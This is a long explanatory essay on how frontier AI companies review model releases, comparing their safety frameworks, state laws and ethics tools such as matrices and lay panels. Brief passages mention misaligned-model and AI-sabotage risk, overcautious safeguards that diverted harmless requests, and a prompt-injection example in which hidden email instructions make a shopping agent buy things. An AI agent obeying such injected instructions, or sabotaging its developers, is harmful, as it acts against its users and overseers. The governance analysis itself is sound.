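Rules about behaviour can still affect a release indirectly. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls the document a shared framework for training, evaluation and governance. If a public panel got a rule added to the Spec and a new model broke it in testing, OpenAI might hold the model back until it had fixed the problem. This is plausible, but no company is known to have delayed a model for this reason.

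### Who keeps control

Researchers have criticised the companies for choosing the question, the participants and how the answer is used. For *Going public*, Groves, Peppin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people, some from the AI industry and others experts on public participation, about its use in commercial AI labs. They found a piecemeal approach that gave participants no decision-making power and had little lasting effect on the labs. The study came before most of the exercises in the table, and the changes at Anthropic and OpenAI suggest that its finding of little lasting effect is now slightly too harsh. The finding about decision-making power still holds, since every company kept the right to reject the results.

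*Big tech driven deliberative projects*, by Malkin and Alnemr, examines why Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each commissioned such projects and what came of them. These are the right things to examine, because a well-run forum can give thoughtful answers to a question that was chosen because no answer would do the company much harm. The British research council had a similar motive when it chose crops as its topic in 1994.

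The people Groves and colleagues interviewed gave several reasons why participation stayed so limited: it is expensive, different teams do it separately, there is no incentive to be open about it, and some staff worry about exploiting participants. It is also hard to ask useful questions about a general-purpose model when nobody knows exactly how people will use it. OpenAI presents its own efforts as a way to help keep humanity in control of how AI behaves, and as something to build up gradually.

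Some of these are good reasons for a company to keep the final decision. A thousand people who spent an hour rating answers have not seen the security tests, and they won't be responsible if the model helps someone commit fraud. A company should not have to follow a majority that prefers a dangerous answer. But it can keep the final decision without also choosing the questions. Parliament could ignore the advice from the Danish Board of Technology too, and the board's panels still wrote their own questions for the experts. An AI company could let a panel write its own questions, including whether a model should be released at all, and still disagree publicly with the answers.

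## How AI companies decide whether to release a model

A few people inside each AI company decide whether to release a model. They follow a safety framework that the company wrote and can change, and they publish much of their evidence in a "system card", a long report that comes out with the model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind go through roughly the same steps.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) added a document on how it meets new legal requirements, but called the older framework the foundation of its approach. Google DeepMind published the third version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025.

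### From the first tests to the published report

A release review starts by testing what the model can do, especially where it might help someone cause a catastrophe. Before launching Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, Anthropic had teams use the model on difficult scientific tasks. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes some of the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. In a scenario involving bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model tended to overestimate how novel its ideas were.

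The company then compares the results with its thresholds. A model reaches Anthropic's lower threshold for biological and chemical weapons if it could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a known weapon. It reaches the higher threshold if it could replace the few experts, perhaps hundreds worldwide, whom even a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon.

Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold. Mowshowitz agrees, but wants to know what score would have reached it, and writes that such judgements are ultimately "a function of vibes". Anthropic (2026) similarly admitted in February that ruling out that a model had reached its threshold for automating AI research required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". The tests produce numbers, but someone still has to judge what they mean, as with the scores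 in an ethical matrix.

A model that crosses a threshold needs safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model offered under two names. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards, and organisations have to apply for access. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, its safeguards passed risky queries to an older, weaker model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes caught harmless requests, because the company had tuned them cautiously to release the model "both safely and quickly". The early launch therefore meant that some biologists and security researchers with legitimate questions got answers from the weaker model.

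Internal advice comes next. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group made up of staff reviews one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. The Decoder describes these reports as the basis for approval decisions. The group makes a recommendation, but the chief executive, or someone the chief executive appoints, makes the final decision and can act without waiting for the group.

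When a model reaches one of Google DeepMind's thresholds, staff prepare a "safety case", a structured argument that the safeguards have made the risk acceptable. One of the company's own governance bodies must find the argument adequate before the model's general release.

At Anthropic, specialists write a Risk Report that covers the company's models together, and they collect criticism from colleagues. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also includes Claude's review of part of the assessment. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, then decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether to go ahead. The report must explain whether the benefits to the world justify the risks, but the policy does not list the groups who might gain or lose, or require the company to explain why anyone needs a new model.

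Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and releases many models between reports. It publishes a system card for each one, and has promised to publish a risk analysis for any model significantly more capable than those it has already assessed.

### Who can object, and when

Anthropic's management is overseen by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose some of the directors. Normally both bodies learn of a decision after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have made it. The decision needs their approval only if the company's case depends heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that its model adds little to the danger that rivals' models already pose. Requiring approval in that case is sensible, because a company can always find a rival to point to.

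Anthropic's employees have more opportunities to object than most workers. At least 200 of them receive the full Risk Report, and any employee can report a breach of the policy anonymously. But an employee who thinks Anthropic followed its policy and still shouldn't release the model has only the ordinary feedback channels. The annual outside review of the policy also covers only whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether its decisions were good.

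OpenAI's board has more formal power over individual decisions. Its Safety and Security Committee can review management's decisions, and the board can reverse them.

Some outsiders test models before launch. METR, an American nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, tested Mythos 5.1, and both METR and the UK government's AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5.2. OpenAI brings in outside testers when it thinks a launch warrants them. Google DeepMind gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 in 2025. These testers are technical specialists who can publish criticism but cannot stop a launch. The public exercises the companies have commissioned play no formal part in these steps.

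A deeper outside review of Anthropic came too late to affect the models it covered. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared on 5 November but assessed models from 15 July. METR had seen a private version of Anthropic's August risk report and extensive other data. Anthropic could remove confidential information from the review, and METR could disclose any such removals. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

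That threshold soon caused confusion. Anthropic considers it crossed if AI doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. In the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed it, "though this assessment is uncertain". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the next day Anthropic told investors in an amended prospectus that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build.

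Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. But customers who read the system card on launch day got a more reassuring picture than investors did a day later. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic should have declared the threshold crossed for Mythos 5.2, and cites a METR estimate that AI was speeding up research inside the company by a factor of about 1.9, possibly up to 3. But the estimate may not measure the same thing as the threshold. Since July, Anthropic has based the threshold only on whether the rate of progress actually doubles, not on how it compares with what progress would have been without AI.

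The wording affects when Anthropic must bring in an outside reviewer. A full external review is required only if a Risk Report covers a model past this threshold and the public version leaves out information that a reader would need to judge the risk. The Trust can also request one. It's unclear whether a statement about models that Anthropic expects to build is enough to trigger this requirement.

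Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company now works with "embedded evaluators", independent assessors who have much the same access as employees. They could object before a decision instead of months after it, though Amodei does not propose that they represent the public.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
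| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a delegate | An internal governance body |
| Who can object | Staff; the board and Trust, with a veto in some cases | Safety Advisory Group; the board, which can reverse decisions | Internal safety reviewers |
| What outsiders see before release | Selected testers try the model | Selected testers, when OpenAI thinks it necessary | Selected testers try the model |
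| Harms with a threshold | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI; automated research | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself | Weapons of mass destruction; cyberattacks; manipulation; automated AI research; loss of control |

### Harms inside and outside the frameworks

All three frameworks are about disasters. Anthropic limits its policy to the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or to the stability of global systems. OpenAI defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.

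According to The Decoder, a risk must also be plausible, measurable, severe, new and irreversible before OpenAI tracks it. OpenAI applied these criteria when it removed persuasion from its tracked risks in 2025. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported that the company no longer treated mass manipulation as a critical risk. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepts that society has to provide some of the answer to persuasive AI, but denies that this relieves OpenAI of responsibility.

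A few months later, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its release review, although another company had decided to leave that harm out of its own thresholds. Nobody outside either company had a right to take part in deciding which harms get thresholds, even though that choice partly determines which objections can delay a launch.

None of the three companies sets a threshold for effects on workers. Suppose a new model lets publishers replace thousands of translators. The harm is plausible and measurable, and if enough other occupations were affected, the cost could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. But the harm would probably build up over several releases from different companies, and none of OpenAI's tracked categories covers it. A reviewer could therefore judge every risk in the framework acceptably low without considering the effect on translators.

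A release review considers some harms to people who never use the product, but not others. It considers a stranger who might die in a biological attack. But a pensioner who loses her savings to a fraudster using a chatbot depends on ordinary rules against misuse, which Anthropic keeps in a separate usage policy. The company also studies effects on society outside the framework.

System cards cover more than the frameworks do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 includes tests on bias, users' wellbeing and requests that might break the usage policy. The card for the 5.2 models also includes an assessment of the model's own welfare. But these tests have no published threshold that would stop a release. The 5.1 models had mixed results compared with the previous version on standard safety tests, including those on wellbeing and bias, and Anthropic still released them.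 It may have been right to, but an outsider cannot tell how bad the results would have had to be to stop the release.

A company can act on a harm that its framework leaves out. Anthropic's policy has thresholds for weapons, sabotage and automated research, but none for cyberattacks by human users. Yet Anthropic imposed its strongest restriction on any model because of cyberattacks.

### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2

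Anthropic made an early version of Claude Mythos Preview available to its own staff on 24 February 2026, after spending 24 hours reviewing whether the model was safe enough for them to use. It had never done such a review before an internal release. On 7 April, it published the model's *System Card* (2026) but released the model only to partners working on defensive cybersecurity.

Anthropic held back Mythos Preview because it could find and exploit flaws in major operating systems and web browsers that the software's makers did not know about. In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz compares this with OpenAI's decision in 2019 to withhold the language model GPT-2 at first. OpenAI was being generally cautious, since nobody knew what a machine that wrote fluent text might do, whereas Anthropic had a specific danger in mind, and its partners could use the delay to repair software before attackers had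 a similar tool.

On 9 June, nine weeks after the Preview, Anthropic launched Fable 5 for everyone and Mythos 5 for a small group of vetted organisations. The safeguards described above made the general release possible. Three days later, Anthropic suspended access to both models after a US government export-control order, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, a secondary source. By 24 July Anthropic was again describing Fable 5 as its most capable model for general use, so access had probably resumed.

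A higher risk rating need not prevent a launch. Anthropic released its next upgrade, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, on 1 September, even though it now rated the risk of a misaligned model causing a catastrophe as "low", up from "very low". A misaligned model is one that pursues goals its developers did not intend. The company said recent incidents during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. It released the 5.2 versions on 9 November.

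Other models came out in between. Anthropic issued a *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 on 30 June and another for Claude Opus 5 on 24 July. Google DeepMind released models even faster in the autumn. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, counted four in seven weeks, the last on 18 November (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, November 2026).

At that pace, reviewers have to reuse earlier work. Anthropic often argues that a new model is no more dangerous than one it has already assessed, as it did when it compared Opus 5 with Fable 5. This is reasonable for a small upgrade, but many small upgrades can add up to a large one. Mowshowitz also doubts that Anthropic's method for biological risks would detect a sudden jump in advance.

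### When a company holds a model back

In the first version of its policy, from 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite replaced this with narrower promises about models past the automated-research threshold. Anthropic will delay as needed if it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will also delay if every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that the risk is contained, but Anthropic can't yet match them. It can also pause in other circumstances but has not promised to.

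Anthropic defends the change by arguing that if one careful company stopped while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace. A similar clause allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The argument has some force, because one company's pause does not remove its competitors' models from the market. But if every company reasons this way, each one's release standard depends on what it expects the least careful company to do.

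On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced several voluntary steps, including a delay to the pretraining of Anthropic's next model. Pretraining is the long first stage of building a model. Anthropic had postponed it by at least six weeks, from November to January, to gain time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reported that he might extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

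Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

Amodei calls a six-week training delay very substantial, since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible. He and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Smaller-scale research continues at Anthropic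 during the delay.

These measures are good evidence that a company will sometimes give up revenue for safety when no law requires it. They are weaker evidence that it would do so in response to other kinds of objection. From GPT-2 to the pause in November, companies have said they held back models because of misuse, security, alignment or a government order. None of these companies is known to have delayed a model because it would put people out of work, or because the public saw no need for it.

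### What American state laws require

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. By the time they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report on it that includes a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. This threshold is much lower than OpenAI's "thousands of people", but it still excludes harms that accumulate gradually.

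New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). These developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, and they face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, goes further in one respect. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026). An audit can reveal whether a company did what it promised, but if the auditors measure the company against its own framework, they will not examine harms that the framework leaves out.

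None of the three laws requires an ethical assessment, public input or a regulator's permission before release. Under Norway's Gene Technology Act, by contrast, the government can refuse a product on ethical grounds alone. GovAI notes that the companies' frameworks served as a foundation for the laws in California and New York and for the EU's AI Act. That helps explain why the state laws concentrate on the same kind of catastrophe as the frameworks. It also makes those laws easier to comply with, because the largest developers already had frameworks and published system cards.

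Amodei wants federal law to add compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a limit on how fast AI may improve itself, and controls on the pace of frontier development. In passages quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he also says that states should remain free to go further in most areas, and that complying with the law should not protect a company from being sued for harm caused by its carelessness. Such a lawsuit could help the defrauded pensioner, but only after the model had been released and she had lost her money.

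## Could a grid or a lay panel work inside a release review?

The case for putting an ethical matrix or a lay panel inside an AI company's release review rests on four premises:

1. The method finds considerations that the company's reviewers would otherwise miss.
2. Participants can turn these considerations into a recommendation in the time available.
3. Participants can see enough of the evidence, despite commercial and security secrecy.
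4. Someone who can delay or restrict the release has to answer the recommendation.

The case fails if any one of these is false. For example, good advice may arrive too late or go unread.

Most of the evidence from food and farming is about public authorities. The researchers in Beekman's report thought their frameworks might also suit private organisations "to some extent", if these were large enough to have a wider social responsibility. The leading AI companies are large enough, but there is little evidence on how ethics review works inside any company.

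In the most detailed account, *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (2022), Mökander and Floridi followed the drug company AstraZeneca for 12 months as it prepared for and went through an audit of its AI. They sat in on meetings and interviewed 18 people. In late 2021, an outside firm checked whether the company was following five ethical principles, such as fairness and accountability, that its board had published a year earlier. AstraZeneca was paying for Mökander's doctorate, as he disclosed, so the problems he and Floridi report are more convincing than the praise.

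*An Ethical Toolkit for Food Companies* (Deblonde, de Graaff and Brom, 2007) describes the corporate moral responsibility kit, which combines the ethical matrix with six other tools. The kit came out of the same EU project as Beekman's report, and EST-Frame's *Ethical Bio-TA Tools project* lists it alongside the matrix and the consensus conference as a tool with its own manual. Deblonde and colleagues were still looking for occasions to test it, so it is evidence of what specialists thought a company would need, but not of what works.

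### A grid for an email and shopping agent

Suppose a company has built an AI agent that reads and sends email and makes purchases for its users. Before launch, reviewers fill in a grid with Mepham's three principles as columns and four groups as rows. In each cell, they describe what would change if the company released the agent to everyone without special restrictions.

| Respect for: | Well-being | Autonomy | Fairness |
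| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Users | Less routine work, but some wrong purchases and embarrassing emails | They choose what to delegate, but may not notice choices the agent makes for them | Unclear who pays for the agent's mistakes |
| People it contacts | Quicker replies, but more unwanted email | They may not know that a machine is writing, and cannot opt out | They spend time on messages that cost the sender almost nothing |
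| Workers doing similar tasks | Less drudgery for some, lost jobs or hours for others | Some will have to supervise an agent they did not ask for | They bear the losses, while employers and the AI company gain |
| Possible victims of misuse | Losses from convincing fraud on a large scale | Deception deprives them of an informed choice | They never accepted the risk and may have nobody to claim from |

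Suppose a million people use the agent, and it saves each of them 20 minutes a day. It also sends 20 messages a day for each user, and each takes 15 seconds to read. Users gain about 333,000 hours a day and recipients lose about 83,000. A cost-benefit analysis would record a net gain of about 250,000 hours. The grid puts the loss in its own row, so a reviewer can see that most of the people losing time are not the ones saving it.

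The companies' threshold tests would not pick up these effects. If fraudsters used the agent to take $200 from each of 100,000 people, the total would be $20 million, far below the harm that counts as severe in OpenAI's framework or catastrophic in California's law. The company's ordinary misuse tests would probably cover the fraud, but no release threshold covers the recipients' time or the workers' jobs.

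A thoughtful employee would probably think of all 12 entries in this grid in an hour without it. The grid is still useful because an empty cell makes it easy to notice that a subject has been missed. A release review does not currently require anyone to write down what will happen to the workers, so nobody notices if the subject never comes up.

There is some evidence that a structured review brings out new points. The HireVue audit uncovered the problem with short answers. One AstraZeneca employee said working with the company's AI ethics team had raised "new points to consider". But neither study compared reviewers who used the method with reviewers who did not.

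The first premise is likely to be true for everyday harms to people outside the company, but less likely to be true for technical dangers. For instance, an attacker could hide instructions in an email to make the agent buy something when it reads them. A reviewer who has never heard of this attack will not put it in any cell. Mepham and colleagues advise small groups to get their technical advice from experts they can question, because publications may not show how uncertain the evidence is.

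### Release, restrict, delay or withhold?

The reviewers could then compare an unrestricted release with three alternatives. Under "restrict", the agent asks the user before each purchase and before writing to a stranger, says it is an AI, and can send only a limited number of messages a day. Under "delay", the company spends three months on a trial with 5,000 volunteers. Under "withhold", the company does not offer the agent at all.

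| | Release | Restrict | Delay | Withhold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Users | Most convenience, some expensive mistakes | Slightly less convenience, fewer mistakes | A wait, then a better-tested agent | No benefit, unless they use a rival's agent |
| People it contacts | Much more email, often without knowing its source | Less extra email, with the source stated | Little change during the trial | No change from this agent |
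| Workers doing similar tasks | Some lose work quickly | Some lose work almost as quickly | Three more months to prepare | No losses from this agent |
| Possible victims of misuse | More fraud | Slower and more expensive fraud | Little extra fraud during the trial | No extra fraud from this agent |

Recipients and possible fraud victims are better off with a restricted agent than an unrestricted one, and the restriction delays users by only a few seconds at a time. Almost anyone who cares about strangers would accept that trade-off, so the reviewers can reject an unrestricted release without agreeing exactly how much each cell matters.

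Whether the company should restrict the release or delay it depends on what it could learn in three months. Fraudsters might get around the daily limit by opening more accounts, and a trial with honest volunteers would not reveal that. To find out, the company would have to pay people to attack the system. If it has no plan to do so, a delay only postpones the decision.

The grid stops helping at the workers' row. Restrictions hardly protect these workers, because approving a purchase takes much less labour than making one. Withholding the agent would protect them only until their employers bought one from a rival developer. The grid's entries cannot settle whether the lost jobs matter more than the convenience, so the reviewers would have to judge that. They might reasonably leave the question to governments, which can retrain or compensate people. They could still publish an estimate of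 how many jobs they expect to disappear, to help governments plan.

A sensible recommendation would be to release the agent with the restrictions and publish the number of complaints from recipients each month. If complaints passed a limit set in advance, the company would switch off the agent's emails to strangers.

### Finishing before the launch

Speed is the obvious problem for the second premise. A matrix workshop takes about four months from recruitment to final report, but Google DeepMind released four models in seven weeks in the autumn of 2026.

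AstraZeneca was no faster. Its audit took 14 weeks and about 2,000 hours of people's time, roughly one employee's working year, even though the auditors did no technical tests of the AI systems. The company had already spent more than six months agreeing on its principles and another year spreading them through the business, yet some staff still did not know about the document explaining them when the audit took place. A large AI company could easily spare the hours but would find it much harder to wait 14 weeks.

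Preparation takes up most of a matrix workshop's four months, and a standing group with a ready-made grid could skip nearly all of it. Mepham and colleagues describe how a working party of six might use the matrix. They consider the group's narrow range of views the main limitation, partly offset by how closely six people can work together. Such a group could meet for two days and produce a draft report two weeks later. Anthropic already plans to wait 14 days before using new frontier models for some of its research, so a gap of about that length before a release is conceivable.

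The group also has to weigh the cells to turn a completed grid into a recommendation. In the corporate kit, a company first checks whether its staff can discuss ethics openly and identifies the people its decision affects. It then maps their concerns, partly with an ethical matrix, and weighs the values behind those concerns. After that, it assigns responsibility for acting on the concerns, and finally it evaluates how fairly it treated outsiders.

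For the weighing, the kit uses a "value tree". Deblonde and colleagues give an invented example in which a company divides "good food" into nine values with weights that add up to 1. Food security gets 0.14, half of which (0.07) goes to producing enough food. Food quality gets 0.12, a fifth of which (0.024) goes to taste. The company therefore gives producing enough food almost three times the weight of taste.

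Deblonde and colleagues consider a hierarchy like this essential, because people can always find some value that justifies what they already want to do. That is a good reason to agree on priorities before anyone sees the results for a particular model. The decimals are less trustworthy, because they depend partly on how many branches each value has. In the example, food security has two branches and food quality has six, which explains part of the gap between "enough food" and "taste". For a release review, a short list of conditions in order of importance would probably work just as well.

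The second premise is plausible if the company has a group, a grid and a set of priorities ready before it finishes the model. A company that started recruiting the group only when the model was ready would almost certainly launch before the group made a recommendation.

### Seeing enough of the evidence

AstraZeneca's auditors relied on interviews and documents. They did not examine code, data or the output of any AI system, which surprised some staff. One told the researchers, "I don't see what this has to do with AI?" The auditors also had no full list of the company's AI systems, so they depended on managers to choose which projects to inspect closely. For software from outside suppliers, neither AstraZeneca nor the auditors could see all the data behind it. An employee had asked one partner for such data "without success".

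Mökander and Floridi defend this kind of audit because it requires less access to trade secrets and can improve how a company builds its next system. They accept that it cannot verify what effects an AI system will have over time. A company with excellent paperwork could therefore do well in the audit and still have a harmful product.

Secrecy is a bigger problem for AI companies, because some test results would help criminals as well as competitors. A company could reasonably refuse to tell 15 members of the public exactly how to get past its fraud filters.

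But the panel would not need to know that. Panel members deciding whether an agent may email strangers need to know how often the filters let a fraudulent message through. Specialists with full access could check the company's figures and explain them to the panel. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have.

*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore 2026), an essay written with Taiwan's cyber ambassador Audrey Tang, points out that the companies engage the evaluators and define the risk thresholds they apply, so the evaluators' reports cannot reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. A lay panel would have similar reasons to doubt the reports, but it would have fewer if its members could question the evaluators themselves and the evaluators could say publicly when the company had removed something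 from their answers. METR had a right of that kind when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report.

With these protections, the third premise probably holds for products like the email agent. It is much less likely to hold for a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, because even a summary of the results could be dangerous.

### Getting an answer

The fourth premise has the least support. AstraZeneca's audit was for the company's own decision-makers, and its clearest effect came before the auditors arrived. Because they expected an audit, managers discussed the principles with their teams, and each part of the business had a reason to set up procedures it could show the auditors. One interviewee worried that preparing for the audit was becoming the goal, and had to remind the team that the purpose was "to do the right thing".

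These are changes in procedure. Mökander and Floridi did not try to measure whether the audit affected any AI system, and they report no system that AstraZeneca changed, delayed or withdrew because of it. *Challenges and Best Practices in Corporate AI Governance* (2024), a companion study, says the company got valuable feedback from the outside review, but its authors include AstraZeneca staff who helped run the company's AI governance. *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems* (Mökander, 2023) concludes that such audits help organisations find and reduce some ethical risks but have significant limitations.

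Deblonde and colleagues say the value of their kit depends on whom the company invites and how freely its employees can speak. They have "serious doubts" about open debate inside large multinational companies that are fighting for market share. They say the kit cannot by itself make such companies communicate honestly about ethics and can only help those already willing to do so. AI companies are also fighting for market share, so this warning applies to them too.

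One of the kit's tools could do harm in a release review. It ranks the groups a decision affects by their power and by the legitimacy and urgency of their claims. A pensioner whom a fraudster will target next year has no power over the company and does not yet know she has a claim, so she could easily rank near the bottom. A grid with a compulsory row for possible victims of misuse would at least keep her interests in the discussion.

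A company can object that its executives must keep the final decision because they are responsible for the consequences of a release. This is a good reason not to make the recommendation binding, but executives can still respond to it. The person who approves the release could accept or reject each condition in writing and publish the reasons with the system card. OpenAI did something similar when it said which of the public's suggested changes to its Model Spec it would not adopt.

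A written answer would also make vague judgements more specific. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that people should put up with "some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits. He may be right, since almost any useful technology does some harm, but this judgement leaves out who suffers the harm and who gets the benefits. If a panel had recommended that the email agent identify itself to strangers, a chief executive who disagreed would have to explain why the users' convenience mattered more than the strangers' right to know.

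Norway's experience suggests that a duty to consider ethics matters more than the quality of the advice. Its patent office could overrule an ethics committee without explanation, and did. Its gene technology law, by contrast, required the government to consider ethics, and this led to one ban on ethical grounds alone. None of the leading AI companies' frameworks requires anyone to respond to an ethics recommendation, so the fourth premise is false for now. A company could make it true by changing its own policy.

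### Three places to put the method

A company could ask staff to fill in a grid for each model, keep a standing grid for each type of product, or have a lay panel set conditions months in advance.

| | Time | Independence | Authority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staff grid for each model | A few days | Low, because the participants work for the seller | Advice that can go straight to the decision-maker |
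| Standing grid for each product type | About four months at first, then a few days per release | Moderate, if outsiders help write the cells | A company rule, if the policy requires staff to follow it |
| Lay panel that sets conditions | Six to twelve months, but before the model is ready | High, if an outside body recruits and briefs the panel | Depends on what the company promises beforehand |

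The grid completed by staff is the easiest to introduce, and staff know the product well. But they may all see the same risks. At AstraZeneca, researchers who worked with patient data thought mainly of risks to patients, while people in sales thought of financial and contractual risks, so a company would do well to mix departments. The company could also misuse the results, as critics accused HireVue of doing when it quoted a narrow audit in a press release. Mökander warns that, without agreed standards, claiming that a system has been audited may do more harm than good by making people feel safer than they are.

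Mepham and colleagues say the ethical matrix can be used for a strategic review as well as for a single product. A company could work with outsiders to write one grid for all agents that act on a user's behalf. Staff would then revise only the cells that a new release affects, which would avoid repeating the same work for each release.

An AI company would have to decide which products the grid covers. AstraZeneca had trouble with this because its staff could not agree on what counted as AI. One manager insisted that his team did no AI projects, only large-scale analysis with standard statistics. AstraZeneca responded by listing examples. Its rules covered an automated test that assigned patients to groups in a clinical trial, but not an ordinary statistical test. To keep product teams from avoiding the grid by calling an agent an email feature, an AI company could likewise list the abilities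 that bring a product under it, such as spending money and contacting strangers.

A standing grid can also go out of date. Each update may change so little that nobody reopens the discussion, even when ten updates add up to a large change. The company could guard against this with a full review every year and another whenever complaints pass a set limit.

A lay panel is too slow to assess a particular model, but it could instead discuss what any agent should be allowed to do for its user, and what a company should show before selling one. The Danish Board of Technology similarly timed its 1987 conference to coincide with a parliamentary debate. Panels can also be specific enough to be useful. Participants in the 2025 forum on AI agents discussed approval steps for medical and financial tasks.

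The panel's main weakness is that a condition written in March may not suit what models can do in November. Conditions about effects on people should last longer than those about techniques. For example, "Strangers must be able to tell that they are dealing with a machine" would still make sense after several new models, but a rule about one kind of filter might not.

Combining the lay panel with the standing grid looks better than using either alone. The panel would set the conditions, the grid would record which group each condition protects, and staff would check every release against the conditions. Staff would judge the facts, such as how reliably the agent identifies itself, but they could not drop a condition because a launch was close. This would not help much if the company chose the panel's members and speakers itself, or did not promise to respond.

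### Where the comparison with farming is weakest

The hormone bST stayed the same after its approval, but an AI agent can change every few weeks, so a verdict on one version soon goes out of date. This is another reason to set conditions for a type of product and keep checking them. Frequent updates also make mistakes easier to correct. Nobody can call back pollen from a GM crop, but a company that runs an agent on its own computers can stop it from emailing strangers within an afternoon.

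That advantage disappears if the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model works. Anyone can then copy the model, run it elsewhere and remove the message limit. The "restrict" option would offer little protection, so the reviewers would in effect be choosing between release, delay and withholding. They should demand much stronger evidence before release, because a company that waits can still publish the weights later but can't take them back once they are out. The ethics committee in the Norwegian GM salmon case made a similar argument, that by the time damage was proved it would be too late to repair.

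A grid is a poor way to assess a very unlikely disaster. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of contributing to an attack that kills a million people. The expected toll is 100 deaths, but the most likely toll by far is zero. On a scale from −2 to +2, a reviewer might give this risk the same −2 as widespread fraud that is certain to happen. A lay panel would also have no reliable way to tell whether the chance was 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100.

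Threshold tests by specialists are better for such risks, and a good result in the grid should never compensate for a failed weapons test. Norway's gene technology law similarly rules out unsafe organisms whatever their benefits to society. A panel could still help decide how large a risk is acceptable and for what benefit, since knowing more biology does not give someone special authority on that question.

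In farming, a regulator with no product to sell could refuse approval, and opponents could challenge its decision in court, whereas an AI company judges its own product. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a shared body that might fill part of this gap. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed the work, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies hoped to launch the body by early 2027, without government oversight.

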